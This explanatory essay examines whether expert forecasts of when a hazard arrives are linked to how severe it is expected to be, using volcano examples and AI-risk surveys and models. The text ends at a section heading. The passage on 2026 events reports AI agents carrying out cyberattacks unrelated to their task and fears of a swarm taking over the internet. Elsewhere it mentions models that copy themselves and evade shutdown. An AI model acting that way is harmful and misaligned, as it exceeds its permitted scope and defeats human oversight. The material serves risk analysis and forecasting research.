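# Expert beliefs about when a hazard arrives and how severe it will be

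## What does it mean for beliefs about timing and severity to be linked?

People who prepare for hazards need to know when a hazard will come and how much harm it will do. Measurements seldom settle either question for events that are rare or have never happened, so governments, companies and researchers ask experts to estimate years and probabilities. If a group of experts starts to expect a hazard twenty years sooner than before, they may or may not also expect it to do more harm. Their published figures often cannot show which, because a single probability of disaster may combine a belief about timing with a belief about harm.

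Two hypothetical volcanologists, Alma and Boris, study the same volcano above a city. Both think that the next major eruption has a 10% chance of destroying the city. Alma thinks there is a 95% chance that this eruption begins by 2100, and Boris thinks there is a 40% chance. Alma therefore puts the chance that the eruption destroys the city by 2100 at 9.5%, and Boris puts it at 4%. Someone who saw only these two figures might think that Alma expects a more destructive eruption, even though both give the eruption the same 10% chance of destroying the city if it happens.

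### The terms

An expert's arrival date, which writers on AI usually call a timeline, is the date by which the expert expects the hazard to occur. Experts are rarely certain of a date, so survey designers normally ask for the year by which the expert sees a 50% chance of arrival. That year only summarizes the expert's beliefs, since two experts can both name 2060 while one sees a 95% chance of arrival by 2100 and the other sees 70%.

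Severity is how much harm the hazard does. It can mean the size of the harm, in deaths, money or metres of flooding, or the chance of an outcome past some extreme threshold. AI surveys mostly use the second measure, with varying thresholds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined "existential catastrophe" as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below one trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The same project also used much milder thresholds, such as a halving of the human population.

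Conditional severity is how severe an expert expects the hazard to be if it arrives, or if it arrives at a stated time. A forecast that assumes such a condition is called a conditional forecast. Risk by a date is the probability that the hazard both arrives and does a stated harm before a given year. For Boris, conditional severity is 10% and risk by 2100 is 4%.

Public statements often don't specify which of these the speaker means, and AI surveys differ in whether they ask for conditional severity or for risk by a date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, points out that many experts who give a probability of "doom" give no time period for it, and that some use the word to mean extinction and others permanent loss of human power. If Boris says only "10%", he could mean his conditional severity, but not his risk by 2100. If he is sure that the volcano will erupt eventually,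 he could also mean his probability that the next eruption, whenever it comes, destroys the city.

### Separable and linked beliefs

An expert's beliefs about timing and severity are separable if learning the arrival date would not change the expert's conditional severity. In symbols, let T be the time of arrival and S the severity. Beliefs are separable when

$$E[S \mid T = t] \text{ is the same for every } t.$$

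If the value changes with t, the beliefs are linked. To find out whether Alma's beliefs are linked or separable, a colleague could ask her how likely the eruption is to destroy the city if it begins in 2030, and how likely if it begins in 2090. Equal answers would suggest that her beliefs are separable. If she gave 15% for 2030 and 5% for 2090, her beliefs would be linked, with an earlier eruption more likely to destroy the city. Her beliefs can be linked even if she doesn't think an early date causes the extra harm, because the definition concerns only what she would infer from the date.

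Whether beliefs about timing and severity are linked can depend on how severity is measured. Suppose an expert expects 1,000 deaths on average from the eruption, whenever it begins. If it begins in 2030, she is confident that the toll would be close to 1,000. If it begins in 2090, she sees a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 10,000. Her beliefs are separable if severity means expected deaths, but linked if it means the chance of more than 5,000 deaths, which rises from about zero for 2030 to 10% for 2090. A stricter definition of separability would require the whole distribution of possible harms to be the same for every arrival date.

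Statisticians who model earthquakes, fires and similar events use a strict condition of this kind for the events themselves. They assign each event a "mark", such as its size, and ask whether the marks are separable from the events' times and places. *Testing the first-order separability hypothesis for spatio-temporal point patterns* (2020) cites several formal tests of separability, all of which need a catalogue of past events. No such catalogue exists for a hazard that has never occurred, so the only way to test an expert's beliefs about it is to question the expert.

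### How timing gets into risk by a date

Let f(t) be the expert's probability density for arrival at time t, and let c(t) be the chance of catastrophe given arrival at t. If harm follows arrival promptly, the expert's risk by year H is

$$R(H) = \int_{\text{now}}^{H} f(t)\,c(t)\,dt.$$

The integral takes each possible arrival time before H, multiplies its probability by the chance of catastrophe for an arrival at that time, and adds up the results. When c is constant it comes out of the integral, which leaves

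$$R(H) = c \times F(H),$$

where F(H) is the chance of arrival by H. With c at 10%, Alma's 95% gives 9.5% and Boris's 40% gives 4%. Dividing each risk by the chance of arrival recovers the 10% they share.

Clara's beliefs about timing and severity are linked. She sees a 50% chance that the eruption begins by 2050 and a 45% chance that it begins between 2050 and 2100. She puts the chance of destruction at 14.5% if it begins in the earlier period and 5% if it begins in the later one. Her risk by 2100 is therefore 7.25% plus 2.25%, or 9.5%, the same as Alma's. This figure can't distinguish Clara's beliefs from Alma's, even when combined with the chance of an eruption by 2100, but adding the risk by an earlier year can. If Alma also sees a 50% chance of an eruption by 2050, her risk by 2050 is 5%, while Clara's is 7.25%.

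If a hundred volcanologists shared Alma's 10% and disagreed only about timing, none of them would hold linked beliefs. But their estimates of the risk of disaster by 2100 would be exactly proportional to their estimates of the chance of an eruption by 2100, so a researcher who compared the two sets of estimates would find a strong relationship between expecting the eruption soon and expecting disaster.

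The maximum size of this effect depends on the cut-off year, because F(H) cannot exceed 100%. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers that 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave its organisers in February 2026. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. The years by which they saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, ranged from 2027 to 2045. If everyone in such a group saw at least an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, differences in F(2100) could lower one person's risk relative to another's by at most a fifth, which would explain little of a spread from 5% to 95%. The 80% is an assumption, though, and early median dates do not guarantee it. A commenter on the survey noted that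 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting very capable AI soon, had given a range for artificial superintelligence whose 90th percentile was 2195.

### Two groups with similar totals

Rosenberg and colleagues documented a real disagreement much like the one between Alma and Boris. In April and May 2023 they brought together eleven specialists who were concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists selected for a record of accurate predictions. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population, or a very large fall in human well-being. Over a thousand years the two groups' medians were close, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, but the groups differed greatly on timing.

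| When one of the bad outcomes occurs | Concerned group, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Whether this is a disagreement about timing depends on what counts as AI's arrival. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. If that counts as arrival, timing could explain much of the gap in risk before 2100. But both groups also thought that "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would probably exist by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. If arrival means powerful AI, the groups agree about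 arrival by 2100 and differ greatly over what follows it. Despite the similar totals, they also differ greatly on the chance that AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%.

### When harm takes time

The formula for R(H) assumes that the catastrophe comes soon after arrival, which suits an eruption. Other hazards persist for decades and could cause harm in any of those years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models loss of human control over AI this way, using a monthly hazard rate. This is roughly the probability that people lose control in a given month if they have kept it until then. If the monthly rates add up to 0.12 over a year, the probability of losing control during that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

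Suppose an expert thinks that a technology will carry a constant hazard of 0.2% a year from the day it arrives, whenever that is. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 13% if it arrives in 2030 and about 4% if it arrives in 2080, because the period of exposure falls from seventy years to twenty. The expert's view of the technology is the same in both cases, but a forecast that stops at 2100 will look linked to timing, even if it assumes arrival. A fairer question would ask about a fixed period after arrival, such as the chance of catastrophe within the first twenty years.

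### Getting the beliefs out of the experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires those who run one to define the question well, choose suitable experts, review the evidence, reduce psychological biases and record the experts' reasons. To combine the answers, the Delphi method has experts revise their judgements after seeing a summary of everyone's, while the Cooke protocol gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that recommendations on almost every choice of method it reviewed lacked empirical support.

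Even a careful elicitation can miss the link between timing and severity if the interviewer asks about each separately, because the answers won't show how one depends on the other. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for people who build public health models, warns that modellers need to understand such dependencies between elicited quantities and include them explicitly. For timing and severity, this means asking experts how severe the hazard would be if it arrived at each of two or more times. Large surveys seldom have room for these questions, and their results can also depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that different framings have produced substantially different answers from AI experts.

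### Four places to look for a link

Timing and severity could be linked within one expert's beliefs. The definition of separability covers this case, and conditional forecasts are the direct evidence for it. Comments that experts write beside their forecasts can help, but they are hard to interpret. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their risk estimates would change if, by the end of 2030, evaluators concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. One member of the concerned group, under the pseudonym Xander, wrote, "Baseline p(x-risk) of 35%, plus 10% for shorter timelines". This looks like a link, but the estimate was for catastrophe by 2100, so some of the ten points may only reflect a higher chance that dangerous AI arrives before then.

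Timing and severity could also be linked across experts. Each expert gives one date and one severity, and the researcher checks whether experts who give earlier dates tend to give higher severities.

Beliefs about timing and severity can be compared across different hazards. An expert might rate a pandemic as near and an asteroid strike as distant but far more destructive. Such ratings show whether the expert expects the nearest hazards to be the most severe, but not whether the expert thinks an asteroid would do more damage if it struck in 2030 than in 2090.

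Finally, a researcher can repeat a survey and check whether the group's typical severity estimate rose as its typical estimated arrival date moved closer.

For comparisons between experts and across hazards, researchers usually summarize the link with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. All the points lie on a straight line when r is −1 or +1, and there is no straight-line relationship when r is 0. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. If researchers record arrival as a year, a negative r means that earlier arrival goes with greater severity. The sign flips if they use the chance of arrival by some year instead, because a higher chance means an earlier arrival.

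The *Survey of AI safety leaders* found a correlation of r = −0.25 between AGI dates and risk before 2100, so people with earlier dates tended to give higher risks. A correlation of this size accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. Answers of "never" are hard to include because they have no year. Three of Rosenberg's eleven sceptics gave that answer when asked when AI would displace humans. A rank correlation can place such answers last because it uses only the order of the answers.

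### Why a link in one place need not appear in another

Three more invented volcanologists, Dara, Emil and Farah, show how much the results can differ. The table gives two alternative sets of beliefs for them. Each percentage is the chance an expert gives that the eruption will destroy the city. When the question states no date, each expert answers for the date he or she expects the eruption.

| Beliefs | Expert | Arrival date | If it arrives in 2040 | If in 2060 | If in 2080 | Answer with no date stated |
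|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | Dara | 2040 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 10% |
| Linked | Emil | 2060 | 20% | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| Linked | Farah | 2080 | 18% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Separable | Dara | 2040 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Separable | Emil | 2060 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Separable | Farah | 2080 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the linked set, all three experts think an eruption in 2040 would be eight percentage points more likely to destroy the city than one in 2080. But their arrival dates have zero correlation with the severity estimates they give when no date is specified, because they also disagree about the danger in general, perhaps over how well the city's defences would hold. In the separable set, no expert would change their severity estimate on learning the date, but the same correlation is −1.

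Psychologists know this problem well. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) collected cases in which a correlation across people reverses within each person. For example, people with higher childhood IQs drink more alcohol as adults, but drinking does not raise a person's intelligence. The paper quotes another study's rule that "correlations at one level pose no constraint on correlations at another level". *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* retells the psychologist Hamaker's example, in which people who type faster make fewer mistakes, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster.

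These cases involve repeated measurements of the same people, so they only partly match the volcanologists' case. Dara's link is a pattern in what she would conclude on a single day under different assumptions. The warning against inferring what holds at one level from what holds at another still applies.

Averages can also hide links when experts disagree about their direction. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants how economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070 would change their estimate of existential risk by 2100. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower, and four said it would not change. An average of those answers would hide the fact that 18 of the 22 saw a connection. The question was about very fast growth, however, which is not the same as an early arrival of AI.

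Comparing a group's answers over time can also mislead, because the group's makeup may change. Kievit and colleagues illustrate the general problem with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women were accepted at a higher rate than men in each of two faculties (97% against 91%, and 33% against 20%) but at a lower rate overall (78% against 84%), because a larger share of them applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

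The average answers from a panel of volcanologists could mislead in a similar way. Suppose half the members hold Dara's separable beliefs (2040 and 15%) and half hold Farah's (2080 and 5%). The panel's average date is 2060 and its average severity is 10%. Ten years later, a new panel has four members like Dara for every one like Farah, and the averages become 2048 and 13%. The expected eruption now seems earlier and more severe, although no volcanologist has changed their mind. Survey teams can guard against this by asking the same people again.

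## Can earlier arrival be a reason to expect more harm?

A volcanologist who learned that an eruption would come in 2030 instead of 2090 might expect more damage, because the city would have less time to build shelters. Or she might think the date makes no difference. For some other hazards, later arrival could mean more harm. In certain earthquake models, for example, a longer wait allows a larger quake. Writers on AI have made arguments for all three views, partly because people have some choice about when to build advanced AI.

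### Why sooner could be worse

One argument is that a hazard may do more harm if it arrives early, because researchers have had fewer years to learn how to control it and governments have had fewer years to build defences and pass laws. For AI, the research is mostly on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the problem of slow legislation in a September 2026 essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly".

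Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a mathematical example of protection falling behind. They multiply the level of technology by a second factor to get the hazard rate. The second factor shrinks as protective tools and policies improve, but it follows a fixed schedule, (1 + t)^(−2), that faster technology does not speed up. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard over the whole future adds up to

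$$\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{when } k < 1,$$

and to infinity when k is 1 or more. With k at 0.5 the total is 2, and civilization has an e^(−2), or 14%, chance of surviving. With k at 1.5 it has no chance. The functions are only illustrative, and the result depends on protection keeping to its own schedule.

That assumption may be wrong for AI, because safety researchers learn much of what they need from the systems themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models.

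In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar idea to model when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists. Progress becomes very rapid for some weeks or months once researchers can test the finished system, stays fast for about a year, and then slows. If most of the useful work can't be done until the system exists, an arrival ten years earlier also brings most of that work forward by ten years. An AI system that appears in 2030 and spends two years in testing could be safer than one that appears in 2045 and goes straight into use.

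This weakens the argument from preparation but doesn't remove it, since Bostrom still allows for some progress before AGI. Experts also disagree about how much a short period of testing would achieve. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, that getting the risk very small would take many years.

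An earlier arrival also leaves more years for harm before any fixed date, though this raises only the risk of harm by that date. The argument depends on the dangerous period lasting equally long however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if each level of technology has its own hazard rate, a civilization that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each level and so accumulates half as much risk there.

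Competition could make a hazard arrive earlier and also make it more harmful. Companies or countries that fear losing a race spend more to finish sooner, and they save time by testing less. For example, a government might drop human oversight of automated AI research because human reviewers would slow the research down. McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a system without alignment takes less time and effort to build, so a team that skipped alignment work may win the race.

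An expert who learned that AI would arrive in 2028 might infer that developers had competed intensely, and so expect more harm. This inference is not very secure, though. AI could arrive in 2028 because one careful company made an unexpected breakthrough, and a late arrival could follow decades of intense competition.

### Why later could be worse

Waiting can let computer hardware accumulate. If governments banned large AI training runs for fifteen years while manufacturers kept making faster and cheaper chips, developers would have far more computing power when the ban ended. AI capability might then jump within months, leaving people little time to notice problems and respond. Writers on AI call this stock of computing power a hardware overhang. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, adds that abundant hardware lets developers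 rely on brute force, so they can build a powerful system with less understanding of how it works.

Whether a late arrival comes with an overhang depends on the cause of the delay. If AI is late because chips improved slowly, there may be no overhang, and McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress for this reason. Fast hardware progress also tends to bring AI sooner, so hardware can be abundant whether AI arrives early or late.

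Cheaper hardware would also let more groups build the system. McAleese expects that only a few companies or countries could afford to create a superintelligence at first, and that more could as costs fell. Small teams might have no safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to detect, and coordination would be harder with more developers. In the worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists similar dangers among the ways a pause could backfire, such as work moving to less scrupulous developers.

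But this matters only if the wealthy developers hold back while costs fall. If they don't, one of them will probably build the first superintelligence. McAleese thinks that once an aligned system exists, a later, unaligned one probably poses a low risk to the world.

### State risk, step risk and McAleese's estimates

People who wait for one technology remain exposed to other dangers. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent in it. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from a one-time transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition lasts.

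McAleese used this distinction to ask whether total existential risk would be higher or lower if superintelligence arrived later. His answer depends on four estimates.

McAleese estimates that if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI would have been 50%, though he calls this figure very uncertain. He reasons that the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work. For the low end, he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risk. He chooses a figure in between because researchers had done a limited amount of work by 2022. However, Ord's 10% is the risk by a date, so it equals conditional severity only if superintelligence is almost certain to arrive this century.

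McAleese estimates that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, which would bring it close to zero in about fifty years. Diminishing returns could slow this decline, while a growing number of researchers could speed it up. Research may also become more relevant as scientists learn which techniques the first superintelligence will use. McAleese guesses that these effects combine to make the decline roughly linear. His estimate already includes a link between timing and severity, since it implies that a later AI would be safer. His paper therefore works out what would follow from a link of this size but offers little evidence that the link exists.

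McAleese estimates state risk from Ord's figures. He puts the risk per century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural disasters and pandemics. Together these come to about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly fall in AI risk. He concludes that if state risk were the only other danger, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much of this risk.

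*Superintelligence 27* includes an objection to low estimates of this kind. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, so something may usually stop a civilization before it spreads through space. A runaway AI is unlikely to be the cause, because it would probably spread through space itself and be visible. Other dangers might therefore be greater than they look. One reader replied that an AI could destroy a civilization without spreading, and the obstacle could also lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life.

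Technologies such as synthetic biology also carry step risks, because they have transitions of their own. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. McAleese combines these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and sees a possible reason to develop superintelligence sooner. An aligned superintelligence that came first could help people through the other transitions. If it came last, people would have to survive those transitions without its help and then face AI risk as well.

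McAleese concludes that acceleration might reduce total risk if the other step risks are larger than AI risk, or growing. But the value of delaying one more year depends on how the risks change each year, which is hard to infer from the totals. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, while McAleese expects a year of alignment research to reduce risk by a full percentage point. On his figures, delay reduces total risk until research slows down a great deal. The even spread is a strong assumption, however, and a delay during a decade of unusually dangerous biotechnology could add much more risk.

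The other dangers make it riskier to wait for AI, but they don't necessarily raise its conditional severity. An expert who assumes that AI arrives in 2080 has already assumed that civilization survives until then. The dangers would affect the severity of AI itself only if they left the world less able to handle it. McAleese describes one way this could happen, in which war or the strains of climate change ruin international cooperation and countries develop AI more recklessly.

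### What a twenty-year delay costs

Suppose that all other existential risks together come to 0.1% a year, a little more than McAleese's state risks and other step risks combined. Over twenty years they add up to about 2%. A delay of that length must therefore lower the risk from AI's arrival by about two percentage points to break even. If λ is the yearly rate of the other risks and c(t) is the chance of catastrophe when AI arrives after t years, the chance of surviving both is

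$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,[1 - c(t)].$$

The necessary cut in c is smaller when AI is very dangerous. If c starts at 50%, a cut of one percentage point is enough, because half of the futures lost to other dangers would have ended in an AI catastrophe anyway.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) uses the same 0.1% and assumes that AI risk falls each year by 10% of its current value. The table applies those assumptions to three starting levels of risk.

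| AI risk on arrival now | AI risk on arrival in 20 years | Chance of surviving everything, arrival now | Chance of surviving everything, arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.1% | 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 90% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 99% | 98% |

Delay helps a great deal in the top row and does slight harm in the bottom row. In Binder's model, waiting helps as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe arrival exceeds the yearly rate of the other risks. With these numbers, it stops helping when AI risk has fallen to about 1%.

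AI is safer in every row if it arrives later, even in the row where waiting is a mistake. An expert can therefore want AI soon and still believe that an early arrival would make it more dangerous. Bostrom's 2026 paper is an example. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. In his basic model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, even though he assumes that AI becomes safer with time.

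### Why the date might not matter

Severity may depend mainly on how hard a hazard is to control, which stays the same whatever year it arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a version of this view in which developing each risky technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of catastrophe. Three experiments, each with a 5% risk, carry a combined risk of 14%, whether people run them in one decade or over a century. Running them sooner could therefore make a catastrophe happen earlier, but it wouldn't make one more likely.

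Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and test their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Even if Amodei is right, his view is a reason to expect more harm from an earlier arrival only if those choices take time that an early arrival would not allow.

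Beliefs about arrival and severity can also be linked when the difficulty of the problem is fixed. Suppose that controlling AI takes a set number of years of research, starting now. If it takes five years, AI will be safe whether it arrives in 2040 or 2080. If it takes five hundred, AI will be unsafe at both dates. If it takes forty, AI will be unsafe in 2040 but safe in 2080. An expert who thinks five years and five hundred are equally likely could give a 50% chance of catastrophe for both dates. Her beliefs would then be separable, even though her estimate of severity is high. The link is strong only for experts who think the research will take about as long as the time available.

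### When expected harm delays arrival

How much harm an expert expects can also influence the date they predict. An expert who thinks AI is very dangerous may expect governments and companies to respond with regulation or pauses, and so predict a later arrival. If many experts reason this way, those who expect the most harm will tend to give the latest dates. Each of them could still believe that an early arrival would be worse, because it would mean the attempts to slow AI had failed. The correlation across experts between predicted date and expected harm would then have the opposite sign to the relationship in each expert's own conditional forecasts.

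Events in 2026 provide some evidence that fear of harm can slow development. In his September essay, Amodei called on companies to slow their improvement of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He proposed first having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then coordinating among democratic countries, and then coordinating worldwide. The Indian Express reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace AI development.

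The delays that Lifland examines are so short that they would hardly change an expert's median year. Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a more capable new model to help build later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He expects that a six-week delay to a single run of pretraining, the first main stage of a model's training, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued.

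Governments were also less willing to slow down than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposal and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Warnings could also speed up AI development. Bostrom notes that a campaign for a pause may draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries. An expert who expected that response would associate severe harm with an earlier date.

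### The sign each argument predicts

The table shows the correlation between arrival date and severity that each argument would produce on its own. Dates are expressed as years, so a negative correlation means that earlier arrival goes with greater severity.

| Argument | Predicted sign | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Less time for research, defences and institutions | Negative | Conditional severity |
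| More years of exposure before a fixed date | Negative | Risk by a date |
| Competition that cuts precautions | Negative | Conditional severity |
| Accumulated hardware | Positive | Conditional severity |
| More groups able to build the system | Positive | Conditional severity |
| Other dangers during the wait | Positive | Total existential risk, and AI's conditional severity only if the dangers damage cooperation |
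| Fixed difficulty of control, whatever the preparation time | Zero | Nothing |
| Expected harm that leads to pauses or regulation | Positive | Arrival date |

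## Can experts link timing and severity without a good reason?

An expert might link a hazard's timing to its severity even if no argument about preparation, competition or hardware persuades them. For example, dread of a hazard may lead someone to judge it both near and terrible. Psychologists have described several ways one judgement can influence another, but they have mostly tested students and asked about risk, benefit or probability, and seldom about when something would happen. Applying their results to arrival dates therefore requires extrapolation.

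### One feeling behind several judgements

People who see a large benefit in an activity tend to see little risk in it. This is surprising because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so among the activities that remain, the risky ones should usually be more beneficial. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains the pattern with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people consult their overall good or bad feeling about something instead of weighing its features one by one.

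If feelings cause this pattern, it should be stronger when people have little time to think. To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock counting down on the screen, and the other 26 had no time limit.

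The researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their extreme ratings had a large influence. The average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a borderline significant difference. They also calculated a correlation across students for each item, which is closer to what researchers do when they compare experts.

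| Item | Correlation of risk and benefit, time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic beverages | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Chemical plants | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Cars | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| Cellular phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Nuclear power plants | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Average of all 23 items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Without the clock, the average correlation across students nearly disappeared. An expert who spends an hour on a forecast might therefore show little of this effect, but the experiment didn't test thinking for that long. Students without the clock took about 5.5 seconds per rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for the others.

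In a second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After a text about the good safety record of nuclear power, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Its average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts changed the intended rating in the intended direction in only half of 657 attempts. In that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

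These results could have an explanation other than feelings. A student asked how beneficial nuclear power is to society as a whole may subtract the harm before answering, and then a safer power station really is more beneficial. Finucane and colleagues accept that neither experiment rules out deliberate reasoning.

It is also unclear whether a feeling about AI would make someone expect it earlier or later. A person who is frightened of AI might expect it soon and think it will do great harm. A person who dislikes AI because its promoters seem to exaggerate might expect it late, if at all. An enthusiast might expect it soon and with little harm. Frightened people would produce a negative correlation between date and severity, while a group of enthusiasts and people who are both worried and unimpressed would produce a positive one.

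### Does a worse outcome seem more likely?

People might give an outcome a higher probability simply because it is severe. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton studied how people turn words such as "slight chance" into numbers. In one of their tasks, described in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, a doctor used the same words about several conditions, including warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and participants gave the numerical probability they thought the doctor had in mind. They gave higher numbers for conditions that seemed more severe, though their answers also depended on how common the condition seemed.

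The psychologist Adam Harris reviewed this research in his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009), and cites a study by Fischer and Jungermann that found the opposite, with lower numbers for more severe events. He also argues that such results show how people understand language and may reveal little about what they believe. For example, people who are asked to take "a few" marbles take more from a fuller tray. A patient may suspect that a doctor who says cancer is "possible" is softening bad news, and so choose a higher number.

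Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by showing participants the probability in a picture. Participants judged a very bad outcome more likely than a neutral one only if someone could influence whether it happened. The thesis reports seven studies of bad outcomes with this method, and four studies of good outcomes in which desirability had no effect.

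Harris explains the pattern by noting that some mistakes have worse consequences than others. People know their estimates may be wrong, so if an underestimate could stop someone from preventing a disaster, while an overestimate would only waste some effort, it makes sense to err on the high side. That reason disappears when nobody can do anything about the outcome. On this account, severity would affect experts' estimates about AI, which people can choose to build carefully or not at all, more than their estimates of when an earthquake will happen.

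The same reasoning can be applied to dates. Suppose that stating a date one year too late costs a, and stating it one year too early costs b. The stated year x that minimizes the expected cost satisfies

$$F(x) = \frac{b}{a+b},$$

where F(x) is the chance that the hazard arrives by year x. If both mistakes cost the same, the best answer is the year with a 50% chance of arrival. If a late warning is three times as costly, it is the year with a 25% chance. Two volcanologists could therefore hold identical beliefs about when a volcano will erupt and still name different years, because one of them expects more deaths. Asking explicitly for the year with a 50% chance leaves less room for this, though a worried expert may still lean towards an earlier answer.

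An older experiment gives some evidence that bad outcomes can seem less likely. Pruitt and Hoge (1965) showed participants 24 flashes from two lights and asked for the probability that a particular light would flash next. Participants stood to win or lose up to 50 cents if that light flashed. They gave lower probabilities when the flash would cost them money. Harris doubts that this was wishful thinking, because participants could reasonably assume that psychologists would not make them pay to take part.

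### From a higher probability to an earlier date

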